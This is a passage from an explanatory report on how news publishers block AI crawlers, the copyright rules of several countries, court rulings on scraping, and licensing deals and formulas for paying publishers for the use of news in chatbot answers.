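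A publisher can hardly enforce an opt-out without knowing whether the developer respected it. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar pointed to this summary when considering how rights holders could check compliance.

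The duty began to apply in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. They use the European Commission's template to name their crawlers and the main public datasets they used. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken.

A large newspaper would probably appear on such a list, but the Courier might not. The summary also names websites rather than individual articles, and it covers training data, not the pages a chatbot fetches to answer a question. It could help the Courier discover that a developer had ignored its opt-out, but it would not show where a particular answer came from.

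### Japan, India, Canada and the UK

Japan has one of the most permissive rules on AI training. A 2018 amendment allows copying for data analysis if the purpose is not for anyone to enjoy the expression in the work, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The rule addresses analysis directly, which US fair use does not, and has no opt-out like the one in the EU's exception. The leading press cases therefore concern retrieval rather than training. The Yomiuri Shimbun sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025 over about 120,000 articles, and Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun sued later that month. Nikkei and the Asahi also allege that Perplexity cited them as sources for false information. The cases should test a narrower Japanese rule that lets search services display minor portions of works.

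In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. ANI accuses OpenAI of training on its reports and says ChatGPT attributed invented stories to the agency. OpenAI has disputed the court's jurisdiction, arguing that its training and servers are abroad. Indian law allows fair dealing only for listed purposes, such as criticism and reporting current events, so OpenAI has less room to argue its case than under US fair use. In December 2025, a government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Publishers could not refuse, but developers would pay royalties through a central body. Under the *Meta* ruling, the EU's current directive does not allow press publishers to be given a right to payment without a right to refuse.

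In Canada, the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail, CBC and other news organisations sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024. They allege that OpenAI infringed copyright, got around technical protections and broke their websites' terms of use, and they seek up to C$20,000 per article. A year later the Ontario court rejected OpenAI's argument that the court had no authority to hear the case, but did not decide whether the copying was legal. Canadian law permits fair dealing for listed purposes and has no specific exception for commercial data mining. To rely on fair dealing, OpenAI would have to show that its copying served a listed purpose such as research, which Canadian courts interpret generously.

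The UK allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception for commercial training with an opt-out, much like the EU's, and musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly. In March 2026 the government said in a report required by Parliament that it no longer had a preferred option. Getty's case is still the leading court ruling. The BBC threatened to sue Perplexity in 2025. A company that trained a model in Britain on newspaper articles would have a weaker defence than it has in the US, which may be a reason to train elsewhere.

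### Can a publisher insist on being named?

The legal systems differ more on when copied wording must be credited than on when facts must be. The table compares the main rules on quotation and news reporting with reporters' rights to be named.

| System | Must someone relying on the exception name the source? | Does a reporter have a right to be named? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for quotation, where possible | Yes, under national law |
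| UK | Yes, where possible | Generally not for news reports or articles written for newspapers |
| Canada | Yes, for criticism, review and news reporting | Yes, where reasonable, unless waived |
| Japan | Yes, for quotation | Yes, with some exceptions |
| India | The fair dealing provision does not expressly require it | Yes |
| United States | No | No, except for certain visual art |

None of these rules gives a newspaper a general right to credit for its reporting. The duty in the middle column applies when someone copies protected wording and needs an exception to do so legally. The right in the last column belongs to the reporter, whose byline might appear without the paper's name. If a chatbot takes only the Courier's facts, copyright law in all six systems doesn't require it to mention the Courier.

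False attribution is a separate wrong, and claims over it have had mixed results so far. GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters, but the Munich court rejected that claim. Getty won a small part of its trademark case because some early versions of Stable Diffusion put its watermarks on generated images. The cases brought by ANI and the Japanese newspapers may clarify how courts treat false credits for news.

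The strongest way for a European publisher to be named in AI answers is to refuse access and then make credit a condition of permission. The Courier could demand that a chatbot name it in the text of every answer that uses its reporting, including answers that restate only facts. Because this would be a contract term, it could go further than copyright law does. But the Courier would need an effective way to block the chatbot without losing readers who find the paper through search.

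## How publishers block crawlers and state their terms

A newspaper can make credit a condition of access only if it has a way to refuse access. Most start with robots.txt, a text file at a standard address on a website that lists which pages named crawlers may fetch. The format dates from 1994 and works only if the crawler's owner chooses to obey it.

### A robots.txt file, line by line

Suppose the Harbour Courier wants its stories to appear in ChatGPT's search results, but doesn't want OpenAI to train on them or open them whenever a user asks a question. OpenAI uses a different crawler name for each activity, so the Courier could publish this file:

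```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

Each "User-agent" line names a program, and the line below it gives the rule for that program. The slash stands for every page on the site.

- **OAI-SearchBot** finds pages for ChatGPT's search results. The Courier could leave this rule out, because a crawler may fetch anything the file doesn't forbid, but it would need the rule if it later refused all unnamed crawlers.
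- **GPTBot** collects text that OpenAI may use for training.
- **ChatGPT-User** opens a page in response to a user's question.

The third rule may have no effect. OpenAI promised in 2023 that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt, but it now warns in its documentation that the rules "may not apply" because a user starts each visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* describes how the company removed the earlier wording. OpenAI is treating the program like a web browser, which doesn't check robots.txt. But a browser shows the reader the Courier's page, with its byline, advertisements and subscription offers, while ChatGPT may show only two sentences and a link.

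Even for ordinary crawlers, compliance is voluntary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, writes in its *Robots Exclusion Protocol* that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization".

### Blocking at the server

A publisher can also set its server to return an error instead of the article when a crawler requests it. The crawler can't ignore this, but the server must first recognise the crawler. Each request carries a name, which can be false, and Google warns that other crawlers often pose as Googlebot, its search crawler. Careful publishers therefore check the internet address a request comes from against the lists of addresses that companies such as OpenAI publish. Many publishers pay a firm such as Cloudflare or Akamai to do this.

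Checking IP addresses exposes a program that falsely claims to be GPTBot, but is much less useful against one that poses as an ordinary reader. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, barred all crawlers from them, and asked Perplexity about their contents. Cloudflare reported that Perplexity gave detailed answers, and that when the sites refused Perplexity's named crawler, a program posing as the Chrome browser fetched the pages. Perplexity denied that the traffic was its. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it has an interest in the result, but the Times makes a similar accusation. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025), the newspaper alleges that Perplexity ignored its robots.txt file and got around a "hard-block".

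### The law on getting past a block

Whether a publisher blocks crawlers or only asks them to stay out matters in US law. Section 1201 of the copyright statute bans circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI broke this rule by ignoring robots.txt files that disallowed GPTBot.

Judge Stein dismissed the claim on December 15, 2025. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. He reasoned that the file is not an access control because a crawler needs no password or other step to reach the page. Even if it were, he added, disregarding an instruction is not circumvention, which requires something like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer. Ziff Davis had cited a Pennsylvania case that reached the opposite conclusion, but in that case the Wayback Machine,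 a web archive, refused to show users pages that a robots.txt file covered.

The ruling doesn't make the copying lawful. Ziff Davis can still sue for infringement, and could use the ignored file as evidence that OpenAI knew it lacked permission.

A case involving a stronger barrier was more successful in July 2026, when Judge Paul Engelmayer of the same court let Reddit pursue most of its circumvention claims against Perplexity and SerpApi, which sells a tool for scraping Google's search results. Reddit blocks unlicensed scrapers from its site. Reddit (2025) alleges that SerpApi and two other companies took its users' posts from Google instead, opening almost three billion results pages in two weeks. Reddit also says that it created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity repeated its contents within hours.

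Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, a system that uses hidden tests and CAPTCHAs to keep automated programs out. The defendants argued that a system can't control access if any human can read the page. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that Judge Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He held that Perplexity could be liable as well as SerpApi, because Perplexity allegedly ran the searches itself.

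Under these two rulings, the Courier would get more legal protection from a CAPTCHA than from robots.txt. But Engelmayer was assuming that Reddit's allegations were true, and the law is unsettled. In the same month, a California judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi but allowed Google to refile it. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, and that barriers aimed at AI companies also shut out everyone else. The first objection is weaker for a newspaper, which usually owns its articles, but the second applies equally to news, since researchers and archivists use crawlers too.

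Websites can also turn to contract law against crawlers. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, in a case concerning 100,000 alleged visits by its bots. Her ruling concerned which court should hear the case, so Reddit still has to prove that Anthropic broke the agreement.

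### How articles get through anyway

Blocking a crawler does not remove copies that already exist. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, five months after it released GPT-4, so no publisher could have kept its articles out of GPT-4's training data by blocking GPTBot by name. Ziff Davis alleges that OpenAI used existing collections of scraped pages as well as its own crawler.

The best-known collection is Common Crawl's, which goes back to 2008. Its crawler, CCBot, follows robots.txt, so the Courier can keep new articles out, but old ones are harder to remove. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that articles from publishers that had asked for removal were still in the archives, which Common Crawl stores in a format not designed for deletion. Even if Common Crawl deleted a story, it couldn't recall the copies that AI developers had already downloaded.

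The Courier's robots.txt file applies only to its own site, so if the paper syndicates a story to a news portal that allows crawlers, ChatGPT can read it there. A publisher could prevent this by requiring its partners to block the same crawlers, though they might then pay less for the stories.

An AI company can also buy a site's text from someone else who crawled it. On November 2, 2026, the New York Times sued Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine. The New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel filed a similar suit hours later. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Brave sells access to an index of more than 30 billion pages, and that both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers. *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that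 the papers argue this cuts into their income from subscriptions, advertising and licences.

Brave openly says that it hides its crawler's identity because some websites admit only Google. It promises to skip any page that Googlebot isn't allowed to crawl. The Courier therefore can't use robots.txt to block Brave without also blocking Google. Brave has a reasonable complaint about competition, since sites that admit only Google make it hard to build another search engine. That complaint would be a better justification for hiding the crawler's name to run a search engine than for reselling the text.

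One issue in an older case is how much text Brave resells. Brave sued News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, in March 2025 after receiving a legal threat, and News Corp countersued in July 2026. News Corp's *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) says that a traditional search snippet has about 50 words. It alleges that, at least until March 2025, Brave's service for AI companies returned up to five excerpts for each search result, each roughly 150 to 260 words long. Five of the longest would total 1,300 words, which is longer than many news stories. According to Stempel (2026), Brave argues that its indexing, snippets and summaries are fair use.

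The Daily News group also accuses Brave of unjust enrichment under New York law. Judges Stein and Engelmayer both dismissed such claims because federal copyright law overrides them, so this one may be dismissed too.

Some paywalls also fail to stop crawlers, because they send the whole article and hide it with code that crawlers such as Common Crawl's don't run. A paywall is much harder to get past if the server checks for a subscription before sending the text, but then search engines can't index the article either unless the publisher makes an exception for them. Courts may treat the two kinds differently, since taking text that a server sends to everyone looks more like disregarding a request than circumventing a technical barrier.

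Paywalls have become an issue in the Times's case too. Filings unsealed on September 17, 2026 allege that the AI companies got past paywalls, which publishers hope will weaken the fair use defence, according to *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). The same filings show that Microsoft recorded click-through rates to the Times's and the Daily News group's sites that were 83% to 93% lower from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search.

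### When one crawler does two jobs

OpenAI's separate crawlers let a publisher refuse training and keep its place in search. Google's arrangement is less flexible. A publisher can use the robots.txt name Google-Extended to control whether its pages help improve Google's Gemini products, but Googlebot still fetches the pages because Google-Extended isn't a separate crawler. Google-Extended also doesn't cover AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of search. Blocking Googlebot altogether also affects a site's place in Google Search, Discover and News. The "nosnippet" tag keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews, but it also removes the description under the page's ordinary search link.

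Suppose Google would send the Courier 50,000 visitors a month if AI Overviews didn't exist. If AI Overviews reduced clicks by 19%, the average across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the Courier would still get about 40,500. It would lose nearly all of those visitors if it blocked Googlebot, and few newspapers could withstand that loss.

Search companies can technically give websites separate controls for search results and chatbot answers. Since 2023, Microsoft has let websites use page tags to limit what its chatbot takes from them while still appearing in Bing's results.

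Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, sued Google over this in Washington in September 2025. It argues that Google uses its search monopoly to make publishers supply material for AI answers that compete with them. This is an antitrust claim, so it doesn't depend on whether the answers copy protected expression. Google says that AI Overviews make search more useful and send visitors to a wider range of sites. In January 2026, it asked the court to dismiss the case.

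The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' work for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately, and without letting them refuse and still keep their search traffic. EU law sets no deadline for such investigations.

The UK has gone furthest. In June 2026 its Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews without losing their search ranking. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide. American publishers may therefore get them before any court rules on Penske's claim. *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* (Southern, 2026) reports that the order also requires clearer attribution. This is unusual, because most rules on crawling cover permission but not credit.

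Opting out may not bring back many readers. If the Courier withdrew its story about the lead tests, Google could still show an overview based on the Daily Ledger's rewrite, and readers would have just as little reason to click. The Courier would also lose its chance of being linked there. Opting out helps more when a publisher has facts that nobody else has repeated, or when many publishers opt out together.

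### How many news sites block, and what it costs them

News sites block AI crawlers far more often than other websites do. In late 2025, the marketing software company BuzzStream checked 100 leading British and American news sites and found that 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one crawler used for search or live answers. For websites in general, specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that 13% of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026 had rules for AI crawlers, though some of those rules may allow crawlers instead of blocking them.

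The most direct drawback of blocking crawlers is disappearing from answers. OpenAI says sites that block OAI-SearchBot won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though they can still appear as navigational links. The BBC's absence from ChatGPT's answers in the IPPR study is probably an example.

Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce visits by people. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman compared large publishers that blocked AI crawlers with similar ones that didn't. Blocking was followed by a 23% fall in total traffic and a 14% fall in visits by people. The missing crawlers could account for part of the fall in total traffic, but not for the fall in visits by people.

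A 14% loss is surprisingly large, since chatbots sent news sites only a small share of their visitors in this period. Publishers also chose whether to block, and those that did may have been losing readers for other reasons. A better test would have a publisher block crawlers from a random selection of its articles and compare visits to the blocked and unblocked articles.

### Newer ways to state terms

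A robots.txt rule can only allow or block a named crawler. Several newer systems let publishers state what a crawler may do with a page, what its operator must pay, or who made the work.

| System | What the publisher provides | What the AI company should do | Who has agreed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF AI preferences | A usage rule in robots.txt or sent with each page | Respect the stated preference | Voluntary, even if the drafts become a standard |
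| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | A link in robots.txt to a file of licence terms | Accept the terms or leave the page alone | More than 1,500 media and technology organisations backed it by December 2025, but no leading AI developer had committed to obey it |
| Pay per crawl | A price, set through Cloudflare | Pay, or receive no page | Only crawlers whose owners register can pay |
| C2PA | A signed record of a work's origin | Keep the record and show it | Google, OpenAI and Microsoft are members, but membership doesn't require chatbots to show it |

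The IETF's working group began in 2025 and missed its first deadline that August, partly because its members disagreed about how to distinguish search from AI use. Under its drafts, the Courier could use a line such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to refuse training by every company at once, so it wouldn't have to keep up with new crawler names. The line wouldn't set any terms for crediting the newspaper.

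OpenAI announced a simpler version of the same idea on October 30, 2026. According to Search Engine World, the company will support a shared robots.txt rule that uses the made-up crawler name "__usage_ai-training". Publishers should keep their GPTBot rules until OpenAI says the new rule is active. The new rule covers only training, so it won't affect answers drawn from live pages.

RSL can express more complicated terms. The Courier could let anyone use its stories in return for credit, or charge for each crawl or each answer. RSL is the only one of the four systems that lets a publisher make attribution a condition of use. But the file can't stop a crawler, so if an AI company ignores the terms, the publisher has to block it at the server or sue.

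Cloudflare's pay per crawl, launched as a trial in July 2025, withholds a page until the crawler agrees to pay. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. If the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page and collects the money. The crawler signs its requests with a cryptographic key to prevent impersonation. A company that has paid for a page can still use it without naming the source, and it pays per fetch, however many answers it builds from the page.

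The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include the BBC and Adobe, has a standard for recording a file's origin. A publisher's software attaches a record of who made the file and how it was edited, along with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The software then digitally signs the record, so anyone can check who signed it and whether the contents have changed since. An extension can also record that the owner refuses to allow AI training on the file.

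The system suits photographs better than reporting. A photo is usually copied as a whole file, while a chatbot takes a few sentences from an article, and the extractors that strip bylines could strip a signed record too. If the Ledger rewrote the Courier's story and signed the result, the signature would be valid, but it would prove only that the Ledger published those words. A chatbot that relied on it would credit the Ledger instead of the Courier.

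## Licences and payment for the use of news

A publisher that can block a chatbot's crawlers can also sell access through a contract called a licence. Publishers rarely release these contracts, so outsiders have to work out their terms from company announcements and news reports that cite unnamed sources.

### What a licence contains

Some licences let the AI company train models on a publisher's archive. The New York Times's deal with Amazon does, according to the newspaper's statement in The Star's *New York Times partners with Amazon for first AI licensing deal* (2025). The Washington Post's 2025 deal with OpenAI does not mention training, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. OpenAI's *Strategic Content Partnership with TIME* says the company will use 101 years of the magazine's archives to "enhance its products", which may or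 may not include training.

Licences can also cover new articles, which a chatbot uses to answer questions. Agence France-Presse supplies the French company Mistral with about 2,300 stories a day. Licensing a news feed probably gives a publisher more lasting bargaining power than licensing an archive for training, because the publisher can cut off the feed as soon as the payments stop. A company that has trained a model on an archive keeps most of the benefit after the contract ends.

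The public terms are vague about how much text a chatbot may display. The Times said Amazon may display "summaries and short excerpts" but gave no word limit, although displaying six paragraphs would affect the newspaper very differently from displaying one sentence.

Promises of credit vary too. OpenAI promised Time a citation and a link, while Amazon will include attribution and links to the New York Times only "in some instances", according to National Technology News' *New York Times strikes first AI licensing deal with Amazon*. On November 30, 2026, Apple announced deals with the AP, the BBC, the Washington Post and others, and said that answers from its assistant, Siri AI, would link to the sources they used. In *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, Scire (2026) describes a trial in which Siri AI named three top stories from the weekend without linking to their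 sources, and its only two links went to unrelated items. A few questions on the day of the announcement can't show how Siri AI usually behaves, and Apple may not have added the licensed articles by then.

Even if Apple keeps its promise, Siri AI could link to the Daily Ledger's rewrite of the Harbour Courier's story. To be sure of credit, the Courier would need a clause requiring the chatbot to name in its answer the outlet that broke the story. None of the public descriptions of these deals mentions such a clause.

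The other main terms concern reporting, duration and exclusivity. Microsoft promises usage reports to publishers in its content marketplace. Axios's deal with OpenAI lasts three years. Axel Springer told Fortune (2023) that its deal with OpenAI was not exclusive, so it can sell the same articles to other companies. Some publishers also receive benefits other than cash. OpenAI paid for Axios to open four local newsrooms, and OpenAI (2026) says it gives the Brazilian publishers Folha and UOL access to its software.

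### What the deals are worth

| Publisher and AI company | Date | Scope | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | 2024 | Five-year licence | More than $250 million in total |
| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | Summaries, short excerpts and training | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | US and UK content, for live answers and training | Up to $50 million a year |
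| Reach and Amazon | March 2026 | Use in Amazon's AI products | Payment by use, amount undisclosed |
| Folha, UOL and OpenAI | May 2026 | Summaries with credit and links | Undisclosed |
| Bennett, Coleman (Times of India) and OpenAI | September 2026 | Live and archived content, shown as excerpts or summaries with credit and links | About $5 million a year |
| Indian Express Group and OpenAI | 2026 | Content partnership | About $3 million a year |

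The companies announced most of what the deals cover, but the dollar figures come from press reports. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) attributes the estimates of the two Indian deals' value to the trade publication exchange4media. The marketing firm Foundation notes that neither OpenAI nor Bennett, Coleman has confirmed the $5 million figure.

The Wall Street Journal was first to report the value of the New York Times's deal with Amazon, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*. The Journal also reported the value of the deal between its owner, News Corp, and Meta. Roush (2026), in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*, quotes that story, which relied on people familiar with the matter for the terms. Such people may have an interest in a high figure, because it becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. TheWrap's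 *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* reports that the two companies confirmed the deal but not its terms.

The largest licences bring in little compared with the publishers' other revenue. Amazon's fee is close to 1% of the Times's annual revenue, according to EMARKETER's *The New York Times cashes in on AI's hunger for premium news*. News Corp's two deals could together bring in about $100 million a year, which is also about 1% of its revenue at the latest quarter's rate of $2.28 billion. The effect on profit is larger, because selling the same articles again costs almost nothing. The deals would bring in about $25 million a quarter before tax, compared with net income of $215 million in the latest quarter.

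### Licensing to one company and suing another

Many publishers license their work to some AI companies and sue others. News Corp has licensing deals with OpenAI and Meta but is suing Perplexity and Brave. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reports that The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Politico have commercial deals with OpenAI, directly or through a parent company, and are suing Cohere. USA Today Co. has deals with Perplexity, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, and recently sued OpenAI.

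Licences can help publishers with their lawsuits by supporting claims for lost fees and by bringing in money. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the Times's November 2026 results included $4 million in AI litigation costs. Amazon's licence fee comes to between $5 million and $6 million a quarter.

Folha sued OpenAI in 2025 to stop it from collecting the newspaper's articles without permission or payment. A May 2026 licensing deal ended the suit, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL*. Nobody has disclosed the price, so outsiders can't tell how much of it paid for future articles and how much for dropping the case.

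### Flat fees and payment by use

Under a flat-fee licence, the AI company pays the publisher an agreed sum and can use the articles as much as the licence allows. Neil Vogel, the chief executive of People Inc., called his company's deal with OpenAI "all you can eat". The income is predictable and nobody has to count how often the articles are used, but the publisher earns no more if chatbots come to rely on its work.

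Payment by use requires a record of each use and a price for it. Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, has a pay-by-use deal with Amazon's cloud business. Reach told investors in March 2026 that the deal created "a new recurring revenue stream", and by July it was providing "ongoing revenues" (VideoWeek, 2026). Reach gave no amount in either statement. According to Publishers Weekly, publishers are pressing for more deals of this kind.

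Microsoft is trying to automate licensing. Its *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a marketplace in which publishers set their terms and AI developers license articles for particular kinds of answers. Microsoft's Copilot was the first buyer, and Yahoo was joining in early 2026. During the pilot Microsoft negotiated with each publisher separately, but it hopes to replace these negotiations with a standard contract that a small publisher could accept with a click. Microsoft made the same change at MSN, its news portal, which now has 18,000 brands.

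The main difficulty is setting a price. Nikhil Kolar, a vice president at Microsoft AI, said in Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its 'click-to-sign' publisher AI content marketplace* that buyers should "pay for demonstrated value". A sports score might be worth little, while a source with no substitute might be worth a lot to someone making an important decision. That principle could favour the Courier's exclusive, but only until the Ledger publishes a rewritten version that can substitute for it.

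The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* reports that Apple also pays by use, but from a fixed pool. In August, the Journal had reported a nine-figure budget for publishers' content (Katz, 2026, *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content*). If a pool held $100 million and Siri AI used licensed articles a billion times, each use would earn ten cents, or five cents if use doubled. A fixed pool keeps Apple's bill from growing with use, but each publisher that joins reduces the others' share unless Apple adds money.

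Payment by use also gives the AI company a reason to choose cheaper sources. If the Courier charges for its article and the Ledger's rewrite is free, the software can take the same facts from the Ledger.

### Dividing the revenue from one answer

The start-up ProRata shares revenue with publishers instead of paying them a fee. It supplies them with a search box that answers readers' questions from licensed articles and shows advertisements. ProRata keeps half the revenue and divides the rest among its sources in proportion to the claims each one supplied. Its executive Josh Freeman explains this arrangement to Ellis (2025) in *Newstex-ProRata content licensing partnership for fair AI attribution*. ProRata told Press Gazette that sharing revenue is harder with AI answers than on Spotify or YouTube "because you can't count", so it built a system to count each source's contribution.

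*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes a similar division, which comes down to:

Payment to article i = β · r · wᵢ

Here r is the revenue from the answer, β is the share that goes to sources, and wᵢ is the article's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose an answer about the lead tests earns two cents and half of that goes to its sources. If the company credits the Courier with 60%, the Ledger with 30% and a magazine with 10% for its explainer about lead, they receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 cents. These percentages depend on what the company measures.

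Suppose the answer makes ten claims. The Courier's investigation supports nine of them, the Ledger's rewrite supports six of those nine, and the explainer supports the tenth. The answer links to the Ledger twice and to the other two sources once each. It also shares 20 words of distinctive phrasing with its sources: 14 with the Ledger, four with the Courier and two with the explainer.

| Basis for the weights | Courier | Ledger | Explainer |
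|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 0.25 cents | 0.50 cents | 0.25 cents |
| Matching words | 0.20 cents | 0.70 cents | 0.10 cents |
| Shapley value of the claims | 0.60 cents | 0.30 cents | 0.10 cents |
| First to report each claim | 0.90 cents | Nothing | 0.10 cents |

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average amount that each article adds over every order in which the software could have received the articles. If the Courier comes before the Ledger, it adds nine claims and the Ledger adds none. If the Ledger comes before the Courier, it adds six claims and the Courier adds the other three. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so the Courier averages six claims and the Ledger three. The explainer adds one claim in every order.

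The calculation grows quickly with more sources, since ten articles form 1,024 combinations. The result also depends on how the company scores each combination. If it counts claims, the fact that officials hid the tests counts as much as the number of schools in the city. *Fair Document Valuation* presents the Shapley value as one view of fairness and notes that value could also reflect the cost of creating the content. No row in the table accounts for the Courier's months of work.

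### How publishers and AI companies could game the weights

If payment depends on the number of links, a publisher can split one investigation into several pages to try to get more than one cited. Under Perplexity's scheme for sharing advertising revenue, a publisher with two cited pages earned twice as much as with one, according to Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers' share of ad revenue*. Perplexity limited the gain by capping the payout for each query. An AI company could also reduce its bill by showing fewer links, but it would then give less credit.

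Paying publishers for matching words would reward short, quotable sentences that a model is likely to repeat. An AI company could also avoid most of the cost by having its model reword everything, even if the answers relied on the reporting just as much.

The Shapley value does not depend on wording, but a publisher can increase its payment by posting copies of an article. If the Ledger's owner put the rewrite on ten sites and the software retrieved all of them, eleven sources would support the six shared claims. The owner's total would rise from 0.30 to about 0.55 cents, and the Courier's would fall from 0.60 to about 0.35 cents.

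Paying whoever reported a claim first would remove the reward for rewriting other outlets' stories. But this depends on publication times, which a site can misstate, and a newsroom might publish a thin early version of a story to be counted as first.

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, compares rules for dividing payment when several outlets report the same information. The researchers split articles into distinct facts and pieces of commentary, then used a simple model of news reading to allocate payments. When they looked only at the articles retrieved for each question, most facts seemed to have a single source, so the rules gave nearly the same results. An index of the full set of news articles showed that more facts had several sources. Established outlets with large newsgathering operations then received 42% of the money under equal sharing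 and 46% to 50% when payment went to the first to publish.

So a first-publication rule would pay those outlets roughly 10% to 19% more. The finding about retrieval may matter more to the Courier, because if the search returns only the Ledger's rewrite, the Courier would get nothing under any formula applied to the retrieved pages.

The example also shows how small the payments could be. At 0.6 cents an answer, the Courier would earn $60 from 10,000 answers. That equals the advertising revenue from 3,000 visits at the earlier example's rate of $20 per thousand. If the Courier also lost one $100 subscription for every 500 missing visitors, it would be worse off once more than about 270 of the 10,000 answers replaced a visit.

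### Who gets the money

Large publishers have been the first to get deals. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who used to work at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, while Google signs a few more. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* warns that such deals could squeeze out publishers that aren't part of them. Some deals include local papers, but often through a large owner. Apple's first list includes the Arizona Republic and the Tennessean, both owned by USA Today Co.

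Nobody can calculate what share of the money goes to the largest publishers, because most payments are secret. For example, *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) includes a November 2026 headline that refers to a secret €40 million deal between Google and the European publisher Mediahuis. The known payments are very uneven. OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp over $50 million a year, more than six times what it pays India's two largest newspaper groups combined.

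Payment by use might spread the money more widely. In the Microsoft researchers' model, at least half of the money went to publishers outside the premium group. But those publishers range from small newsrooms to sites that mostly rewrite other outlets' stories, so the result doesn't show that local reporting would benefit.

### Collective and statutory licences

A small newspaper could bargain as part of a group. The RSL Collective, linked to the licensing standard of the same name, plans to sell AI companies access to all its members' work for one price. The licence was not yet active when the Reuters Institute described the plan. In Britain, the BBC, the Guardian and the Financial Times helped found SPUR, which develops common standards but leaves its members free to make their own deals. Mediahuis is a member, so its reported deal with Google would not break SPUR's rules.

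In Denmark, almost the entire news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through one organisation, DPCMO. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets in their results. However, no Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI, and DPCMO has sued the company. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, says that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained on Danish articles but refuse to pay.

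The Danish case suggests that when publishers bargain together, an AI company can't sign only the largest one and ignore the rest, but it can still refuse to sign any of them. The company can wait if its users barely notice that Danish news is missing. While they wait, large publishers give up the chance to negotiate a better deal on their own. Competition law may also limit how far rival newspapers can agree on prices, especially in the United States.

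Under a statutory licence, the law would permit the use of news and set a price or a way of deciding it. The Courier could then be paid without hiring a lawyer or negotiating. India's proposal for training royalties works this way, but it takes away the publisher's right to refuse, and publishers need that right to demand credit. Lawmakers could make naming the source a condition of the licence, but they would still have to choose a formula for dividing the money.

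A statutory licence would probably pay the Courier more than it could negotiate alone, but would probably pay the Times less. A collective licence that members could leave would be a reasonable compromise if enough large publishers stayed in it.

### How a fair use ruling would change prices

An AI company that licenses news today is partly buying protection from a lawsuit. Legal costs aside, if it thought it had a 40% chance of losing a case worth $100 million, it might pay up to $40 million to avoid the risk. A ruling that cut the chance to 10% would reduce that to $10 million. The price would probably not fall to zero before an appeal, and a US ruling would not settle the question in other countries.

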